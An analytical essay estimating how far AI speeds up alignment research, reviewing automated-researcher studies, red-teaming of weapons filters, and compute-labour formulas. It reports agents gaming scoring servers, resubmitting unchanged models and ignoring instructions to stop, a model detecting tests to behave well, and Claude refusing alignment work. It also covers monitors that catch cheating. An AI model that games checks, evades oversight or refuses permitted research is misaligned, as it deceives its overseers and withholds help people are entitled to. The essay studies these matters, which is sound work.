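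Ben West suggested a missing factor, how much a kind of work benefits from quantity rather than quality. A thousand examples of an AI trying to insert a security flaw can help control researchers even if none would fool an expert, but there is little use for a thousand mediocre pre-training ideas. Wehner agreed, and thought this favoured control research and dangerous-capability evaluations.

Capability research also receives far more resources. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the figure understates the effort that goes into safety.

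More compute may also explain part of the speedup in capabilities that people attribute to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI, according to Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Outsiders will find this hard to settle because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

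Capability research will probably speed up more than alignment research, mainly because its results are easier to check. Wehner suggests that companies could counteract this by giving safety researchers each new model a month before using it to improve capabilities. The difference would matter less during a capability hold, but it affects how much alignment research is finished before the hold begins.

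### Coding and running experiments

Coding has the largest speedup of any part of alignment research because it is easy to check whether a program runs and passes its tests. Kwa calculates a gain of between 4 and 23 times per hour of coding, so about 10 times is a reasonable round number for well-specified code.

Researchers now rely on coding agents every day. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Like agent-workdays, these figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it.

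Automated review helps, but checking the code still takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that a Claude reviewer examines every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and that a retrospective analysis found it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

How much AI speeds up experiments depends heavily on how long they take and how clear their results are. One example is Dan Braun's work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network's weights into simpler parts that people can understand. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (2025), Braun described how the team had spent most of its time. They ran their current method on toy models with many combinations of settings, then studied the graphs and measurements to try to work out what was going wrong. They then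 either tried more settings or changed the training method, and began again.

The team had more than 20 possible training objectives and many smaller choices to compare. They wanted to see how the choices affected each other, not just which combination did best, so they usually had to test settings in a full grid. A wide grid takes a long time to run and its results take a long time to read, so testing a very wide range of settings at the start doesn't necessarily save time.

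Braun proposed having many AI agents each go through the cycle a few times. People would review a selection of the results, pick promising ideas and direct the agents towards them. Braun thought the models of mid-2025 would get too far off track if left for longer, and doubted that they could design good changes to the training method. But even a list of flawed suggestions might give a strong researcher an idea.

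Braun estimated that 6 to 12 months of work on such tools, with no improvement in the models, could make the research go 3 to 5 times as fast as it had a year earlier. The speedup over the most recent month or two might already have been 1.5 to 2 times. Braun thought a speedup of 10 times would require models that could repeat the cycle more often and offer better ideas, and that such models were probably not far away.

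Two months later, Braun cut the estimated speedup from better tools to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the measurements were harder to interpret. Instead of trying many small variants, the researchers had to choose carefully which ones to run. Braun still believed 3 to 5 times was right for the earlier work, but had generalised too far from it.

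Both estimates were for the same agenda and proposed tools, and only the stage of the research had changed. Estimates from toy problems are therefore likely to be too high for the work that follows them. The lower figure is partly out of date, because the agents of late 2026 can work alone for much longer than the ones Braun used. However, a more capable agent does not make a training run finish sooner, and may not make an ambiguous measurement clearer.

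A reader of the post agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on routine work, but doubted that it was easy to automate. This reader had made experiments quick by building better research software, and expected further gains from more of the same rather than from handing work to agents. If so, researchers could get part of the 3-to-5-times speedup without AI, and an estimate of AI's contribution should exclude that part.

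### Building evaluations and red-teaming

Evaluation work falls into three of Africa's categories. Running an existing test is specified execution, designing one for a known behaviour is open-ended technical work, and deciding what would count as evidence of deception is formalisation. AI can write test questions and simulated situations very quickly, but somebody has to establish that they measure the right thing.

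*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where alignment tests stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers then found the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model was running, and the rate rose to about 8%.

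An AI that wrote tests ten times as fast would have produced many more tests with the same flaw. The useful contributions were the idea that the model might have detected that it was being tested, and a way to check. The problem is worse for alignment tests than for dangerous capability tests, because a model may be behaving well only because it is being tested, while completing a dangerous task shows that it can do the task.

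Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is easier to automate when everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic pays outsiders for ways of getting past its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or beat all of them combined at defeating the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

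Matching hundreds of people on this task is far more than a tenfold gain in output, though Anthropic compared what each side found, not the hours each spent. The result probably applies to other attacks where success is clearly defined. It is weaker evidence about the search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, where a person may have to read a long record of an agent's actions and decide whether anything is wrong.

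### Interpretability

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

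Lindsey attributes the change partly to tractability, but also to more urgent needs, such as investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and to models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. The update is therefore only moderate evidence about which research AI can speed up.

The translation tools do suit automation in one way, because researchers can score and improve them without labeling the right explanations by hand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside a model into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards a closer match between the reconstructed numbers and the originals.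 Agents equipped with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

But the number measures how well the description preserves information, not whether a person who reads it will form a true belief. The researchers had to check their most important findings by other methods. AI can speed up training such tools more than it can speed up deciding when to trust them.

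Some researchers are more hopeful about the older aim. Networks are made of simple units called neurons, and many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, people first have to invent a way to untangle the concepts, which is the kind of problem Braun was working on. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the early evidence for this belief was misread. From preliminary checks of one large open model, he estimates that about 90% of the units examined had one main job, often with related offshoots, and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues use agents to write descriptions of neurons, then test the descriptions, for example by using them to predict when a neuron will be active.

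If Cammarata is right, much of interpretability becomes a huge number of small tasks, each with its own check, and agents could do many of them at once. The speedup might then be much larger than 2x. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Even with a reliable description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out whether the model as a whole is deceiving anyone.

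### Formal theory and concept formation

Alignment theory comes last in Wehner's ranking, with 1.4 out of 10 for feedback quality. Africa also expected AI's progress in mathematics to lag its progress in experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. Both estimates need revising for work that ends in a proof, because AI systems proved major mathematical results in 2026, some in a form that a computer can check line by line. For a precisely stated theorem, such checks provide nearly ideal feedback.

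If alignment theory scored 9 for feedback instead of 1.4, with everything else unchanged, its overall score in Wehner's ranking would rise from 4.0 to 6.3. That would place it third of the ten areas, above every other kind of safety research, because theory needs so little compute.

That score would apply only once somebody has stated the right theorem. Suppose researchers want to prove that a model will reliably align its successor. They first have to define "align" mathematically. A computer can check that the proof follows from their definition, but not that the definition captures what people care about. Africa gives a similar example about an AI's "persona", which a theorist might formalise as a stable state that the system returns to, a hidden variable, or a cluster of similar internal states. Each choice would lead to different theorems, and a proof checker can't be used to determine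 which choice is right.

An AI that only proves theorems would help an alignment theorist about as much as a brilliant outside mathematician who doesn't know what the theory is for. That can still help a lot, because with quick proofs and counterexamples a theorist can discover within a day that a definition has absurd consequences, which might once have taken months. AI would probably speed up choosing definitions too, though by less than it speeds up proofs.

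Africa's estimate of about a 2 times speedup for formalisation assumes this kind of help, in which AI suggests perhaps 20 ways to make an idea precise and a person chooses among them. Africa knew of no good test of how well AI does this. In practice, Claude sometimes refused to help with alignment research, presumably because questions about deceiving or subverting an AI can resemble misuse.

Two developments could quickly raise the speedup for concept formation. Africa points out that AI may be able to achieve research taste by searching through many possibilities, even though it feels like intuition to people. Better ways of deriving testable predictions from a definition would turn some conceptual questions into experimental ones. Until there is evidence of either development, 1.2 to 2 times is a sensible range. The lower end fits Anthropic's report that Claude lags far behind people in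 choosing goals.

### Combining the parts

Suppose an alignment researcher used to spend 35% of the week coding, 25% running and interpreting experiments, 25% on conceptual work and 15% reviewing results. AI makes coding 10 times as fast, experiments 1.5 times as fast and conceptual work 1.2 times as fast, but leaves review unchanged. Dividing each share by its speedup gives the time each part now takes.

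| Work | Share of the old week | Speedup | Time now needed, as a share of the old week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 10 | 3.5% |
| Experiments | 25% | 1.5 | 16.7% |
| Conceptual work | 25% | 1.2 | 20.8% |
| Review | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 56% |

The same work now takes 56% of a week, so the overall speedup is 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. This calculation is known as Amdahl's law. Averaging the four speedups by their time shares would give 4.3, which is wrong because it ignores how much time the slow parts still take.

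Even infinitely fast coding would raise the overall speedup only to 1.9, because coding already takes so little of the remaining time. The speedup would rise to 2.1 if either experiments became 3 times as fast instead of 1.5, or conceptual work became 2 times as fast instead of 1.2. If AI produced so much output that review took 50% longer, the speedup would fall to 1.6.

To get a tenfold speedup, the whole week's work would have to fit into 10% of a week. Review alone takes 15%, so if AI didn't help with review, the speedup could not exceed 6.7 times, however good AI became at everything else. Near-human AI could therefore speed up this researcher tenfold only if it took over some of the review.

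The calculation assumes that the researcher produces the same mix of work as before, so it gives what METR calls a speedup on old tasks, which is normally a lower bound on the gain in value. If the researcher can benefit from doing more of the work that AI has sped up, the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for code gives 10^0.35 × 1.5^0.25 × 1.2^0.25, or about 2.6. The true figure depends on how useful extra code and experiments are without extra thought, and is probably between 1.8 and 2.6 for these inputs.

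Near-human AI should do better on every part. Suppose it makes coding 20 times as fast, experiments 3 times, conceptual work 2 times and review 1.5 times. These figures are guesses, but those for experiments and conceptual work match the low end of Braun's first estimate and Africa's estimate for formalisation. The next table applies both sets of speedups to people with different jobs, keeping each person's mix of work fixed and counting a theorist's proofs as coding.

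| Researcher | Coding or proofs | Experiments | Conceptual work | Review | Speedup with first set | Speedup with near-human AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as above | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Alignment engineer | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Theorist | 40% | 0% | 45% | 15% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Conceptual researcher | 10% | 5% | 65% | 20% | 1.3 | 2.1 |

With the same AI, the engineer gains more than twice as much as the conceptual researcher. These gains measure how much faster people work and don't account for limited compute. Which row best represents the field depends on what alignment still needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe automated alignment researcher mainly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do, without major conceptual advances. If so, the relevant speedup is close to the engineer's. If Africa is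 right that the field mostly lacks well-posed questions, the relevant speedup is closer to the conceptual researcher's. In that case, a team that moved its staff into engineering to benefit more from AI would report a larger speedup but make less progress on finding those questions.

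## Testing AI researchers on alignment problems

A more direct way to estimate how much AI can speed up alignment research is to give AI agents a whole problem and compare their results with those of human researchers. Anthropic published two such studies in 2026, and the agents outscored people in both. Anthropic calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) because they propose methods, run experiments and revise their ideas without a person directing each step.

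Both studies used crisp tasks, which have a clear criterion of success, such as a test score. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no such criterion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers have to study proxies and judge what the results imply.

### April 2026: learning from a weak teacher

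People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. Ideally, the larger model becomes as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels, but at worst it learns to repeat the small model's mistakes.

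Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student an open model with 4 billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

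For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment and the code for the humans' methods. The agents could post findings on a shared forum, copy each other's code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

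The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training examples. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which would be a PGR of less than 0.7. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the results worse, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

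The authors had expected some of the successful methods to fail. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the larger model's internal representation of the data, and scored 0.75. The authors found this idea rather alien, but understanding and checking the agents' methods still took them far less time than inventing them would have.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on checking maths answers and computer code, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

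Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, using its own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. In their technical account, Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, whereas The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both describe the trial as a test of the best method, which had scored 0.97. The method tested estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the student's own preference between the two replies. Sonnet 4's preferences were too faint to be useful, though the researchers had tried only one simple way of reading them. The trial therefore shows that methods from small models can fail on large ones, but it provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

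The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. They had allowed unlimited submissions, and found that a cap helped only if it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

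Because of these shortcuts, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search. The agents could still check their score on that task as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may reflect adaptation to the test. The score of 0.94 on maths suggests that much of the improvement was real.

### August 2026: ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems instead of one. Each problem was a kind of bad behaviour that benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

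The agents began with a survey of earlier research that four other agents had written. An agent would then propose a method, write a short paper about it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and send it for scoring. The rules forbade the agents to use benchmark data or to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

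share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five such benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. With three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on the third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark at once.

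A side experiment showed why one benchmark is not enough. Agents that worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, their method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

In the main runs, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. The top method for each misbehaviour also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains persisted when the researchers applied chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations designed to make another misbehave. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

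These results are better evidence of transfer than April's, but they have weaknesses. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Reaching the highest benchmark scores was also not always worth the extra work. In the two cases Chen and colleagues examined, a mid-ranked method brought nearly all the improvement in Petri's tests, and the winning method added little or nothing.

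For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to write a proposal. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. They needed 8.6 hours on the four failures where at least one human idea scored above zero without harming general abilities.

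The humans never saw a score, so they couldn't correct flaws in their methods. This was a severe handicap because, under the geometric mean, an idea that failed on a single benchmark scored zero. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both were based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

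Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. On jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea. These agents tried more varied methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points helped a great deal, but the April agents received broad directions, while the August agents received detailed proposals. In development runs for the April study, Wen and colleagues also found that a pool of specific ideas Claude had written in advance worked much worse than broad directions. All the August agents could read the literature survey, which was full of human ideas. The August result suggests that agents do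 not need a detailed proposal on a well-studied problem, but it does not show that they can do without human research.

A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none was the method the researchers reported. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. It would probably catch less cheating by agents that tried harder to hide it.

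The last part of the study was closer to what an AI company would want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

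The result is impressive, but the comparison favours the agents. They searched for training data that would give good results on this particular Petri test, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to produce good behaviour in far more situations. The early version had also received some alignment training. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but this seems to refer to the amount of training data, and it does not mean that the research went 15,000 times faster.

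### Choosing the question and the next step

In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Anthropic has tested a small part of this judgement by asking whether Claude can choose a better next step than a researcher. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

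Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. However, the comparisons used 129 moments that Anthropic had chosen because the researcher made a poor choice. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Mythos Preview's overall win rate would depend on how often researchers make poor choices. If it wins 64% of the time after a poor choice and 20% after a strong one, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if at least 68% of the researchers' choices were poor. Few experienced researchers are likely to choose poorly that often. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that Claude is improving at this kind of judgement, but not that it is now better than the researchers it works with.

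Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model receives unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

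The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software fault that the researchers had to repair. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and choice of methods bizarre.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found most serious. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and rarely reconsidered the research itself. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

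There were only two papers, and those who reviewed them knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were very low, and the researchers saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Chen and colleagues used the same model, Opus 4.8, so the difference in tasks most likely explains why these agents did so much worse. An agent with a benchmark learns within an hour or so whether an idea has worked, while an agent studying personas has to decide what would count as a good answer, and whether a negative result means that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small.

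People also still contribute a lot to creating the benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to create difficult but valid tests of AI research ability. In one test, an AI has to avoid proposing ideas that earlier research has shown do not work. Other models tried to solve each test, and a lower score meant a harder test. AI judges rejected tests that were broken, impossible or useless, since these would also have produced low scores.

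Agents working alone built tests that were too easy, and models scored between 80 and 90 out of 100 on them. One sentence from a person about what to measure made little difference on one test and lowered scores by at most 14 points on another. A detailed specification and a selection of source material lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points. Human advice also helped after an agent stopped making progress. In one case, three instructions about how to build the test lowered a model's score to 64, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone.

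Li and colleagues conclude that people matter most when they help form the problem, provided that their advice is specific. The evidence is limited, because each test had only ten tasks and the only baseline was a single run in which the agent had no help. The researchers also supplied the detailed instructions and the source material together, so it is unclear which helped more. Still, the August study found that detailed human ideas added nothing once a good benchmark existed, while Li and colleagues found that detailed human help made the benchmark much better. If both results hold, researchers should spend more time deciding what to measure and less time proposing methods.

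OpenAI's records of its own researchers show a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August 2026 but still rarely did high-level planning.

### Runs by other groups

A few other groups have run similar experiments, though none has repeated Anthropic's comparisons with human researchers. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol an open Google model stripped of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In 12 hours, the agent raised the model's score on unseen questions from 45.5 to 93.3, compared with 79.5 for Google's original version. Harmful answers fell from 470 out of 663 to one. But the model also refused 25 of 348 harmless requests, up from none, which was more than the experiment's rules allowed.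 The result supports Anthropic's finding, using another company's model, that agents can quickly repair a well-defined failure, but the extra refusals show that a high score can hide a new fault.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each one, a group of Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted work to a shared leaderboard. The most successful run aimed to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Its scoring was faulty, and the first attempts already got the maximum score, so the agents invented harder tests of their own and then found a method that passed them. They did much the same when the team repeated the run.

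This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, whose agents needed help to make a difficult test, because Arcadia's agents already knew what to measure and only had to make the measurement stricter.

In another of Arcadia's runs, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing for a controversial claim, and an AI judge scored the drafts. The agents discovered that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher one, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. Resubmitting took over the run, and the agents continued even after the researchers told them to do good research instead. This was also the most common form of cheating in the August study, but it was only a small part of the work there.

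It is also hard to know how much cheating goes unnoticed. Li and colleagues gave the April problem and 12 other research tasks to agents running on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open model. They then tested whether AI monitors could find cheating in the transcripts, most of which contained cheating that the researchers had inserted. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cheating and false accusations. The test required monitors to identify the exact commands, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Even so, the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues found is probably too low.

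### What speedup the experiments imply

PGR measures how good a method is, not how quickly somebody found it, so we can't divide the April agents' 0.97 by the humans' 0.23 and conclude that the agents worked about four times as fast. To calculate a speedup, we would need to know how long people take to reach 0.97, and the humans never reached it. If they would have needed 60 days, the agents were 12 times as fast by the calendar, and if they would have needed 300 days, the agents were 60 times as fast.

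Comparing the improvement with the effort doesn't settle the matter either. The humans' best PGR was 0.23, and the agents, which started with the humans' code, added 0.74. The next table assumes that the two humans worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

| Unit of effort | Humans | Agents | Agents' improvement per unit, relative to humans' |
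|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 7 | 5 | 4.5 times |
| Hours of work | 112 | 800 | 0.45 times |
| Cost | $16,800 | $18,000 | 3 times |

An hour of an agent's work produced less than half as much improvement as an hour of a researcher's. The agents were faster in calendar time because nine of them worked in parallel around the clock, and they were good value because each hour of their work cost little. All three ratios treat every increase in PGR as equally difficult. If the last part of the gap was harder to close than the first, as one would expect, the ratios understate what the agents achieved.

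The August study doesn't show how much AI agents speed up research, because the agents and the humans did different work. The agents proposed, tested and improved their methods, while the humans only wrote proposals. The agents' 6.4 hours are close to the eight hours each human had, but a fair comparison would have let the humans run experiments too.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, and chance typically moved each score up or down by 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value, compared with about 5 points for the highest of four equally good human ideas. Luck could therefore make a small lead over the human ideas look large. The real bias is smaller if the methods differ a lot in quality, and luck on the main benchmarks cannot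 explain the improvement on hidden ones.

The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the GPUs. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. For a clearly defined task with quick experiments, a laboratory can afford to run many more searches with agents than with human researchers.

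It seems plausible that agents could speed up the search for a method by ten times or more if the task has several good benchmarks and each experiment takes less than an hour or two. This is a judgement, because nobody has timed people and agents on the same task until both reached the same score. The estimate also covers only the search. In April, the researchers still had to choose the problem, build three sets of test data, remove obvious shortcuts and look for cheating afterwards.

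For example, suppose a project takes people twelve weeks: four to design the measurements, six to search for a method and two to check the result. If agents do the search in one week, the project takes seven weeks, a speedup of 1.7. If checking takes twice as long because agents cheat in unexpected ways, the speedup falls to 1.3. If checking takes the usual two weeks and AI also halves the time needed to design the measurements, the speedup rises to 2.4. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that designing the measurements will be among the harder parts to speed up.

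For a whole research job, the effect depends on how much of the experimental work has a clear score that agents can try to improve. In the earlier example, the researcher with a mixed week had an overall speedup of 1.8, with experiments only 1.5 times as fast. If agents made all the experiments 10 times as fast, the overall speedup would rise to 2.4. If they could do this for only half of the experiments, because the rest had no such score, it would rise to 2.0.

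## From faster researchers to faster progress

We have to reduce the labour speedups estimated so far to get progress speedups, because compute is scarce, experiments are slow and the people who judge the results have limited time.

### Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute

Greenblatt's rule of thumb comes from an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Mythos. Suppose a company's staff worked X times as fast and also had X times as much experiment compute, meaning computing power for research experiments rather than for training or serving products. Research would then go X times as fast. If only one of the two increases, the gain is smaller. For research on better algorithms, Greenblatt suggests

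research speed = labour speedup^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute is a multiple of its starting level. With a labour speedup of 4 and no extra compute, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to better algorithms and one third to training models on more hardware. Faster researchers don't make the hardware grow faster, so if algorithmic progress is 2.15 times as fast, overall progress is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast.

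Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, with compute taking the remainder.

| Exponent on labour | Research speed at a labour speedup of 4 | Overall AI progress | Labour speedup needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

If the exponent were 0.7 and Anthropic's staff meant a labour speedup, the fourfold gain they reported would have been enough to double the company's pace. But Anthropic wrote in April that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt doubts this, because ten times that fourfold gain is a labour speedup of 40, which he estimates would far more than double progress.

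### What carries over to alignment

The step from 2.15 to 1.75 applies only to capabilities. Training a model on more hardware makes it more capable but doesn't by itself align it, and such scaling would stop during a capability hold anyway. The first part of the formula also applies to alignment research, but the exponent depends on the kind of work. It should be close to 1 for a theorist who runs no experiments, and perhaps 0.55 or lower for a team that repeatedly trains large models.

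One way to estimate the exponent is to look at a team's budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a team buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. A team that spends $9 million on staff and $1 million on compute would have a labour exponent of 0.9. But the method assumes the team can buy as much compute as it wants. If its company rations compute, a small compute budget may reflect a serious shortage, in which case the true labour exponent would be lower.

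The next table applies assumed exponents to the labour speedups estimated earlier for near-human AI, with compute unchanged.

| Researcher | Labour speedup | Assumed labour exponent | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment engineer training large models | 4.9 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| Researcher with a mixed week | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Theorist | 2.9 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Conceptual researcher | 2.1 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

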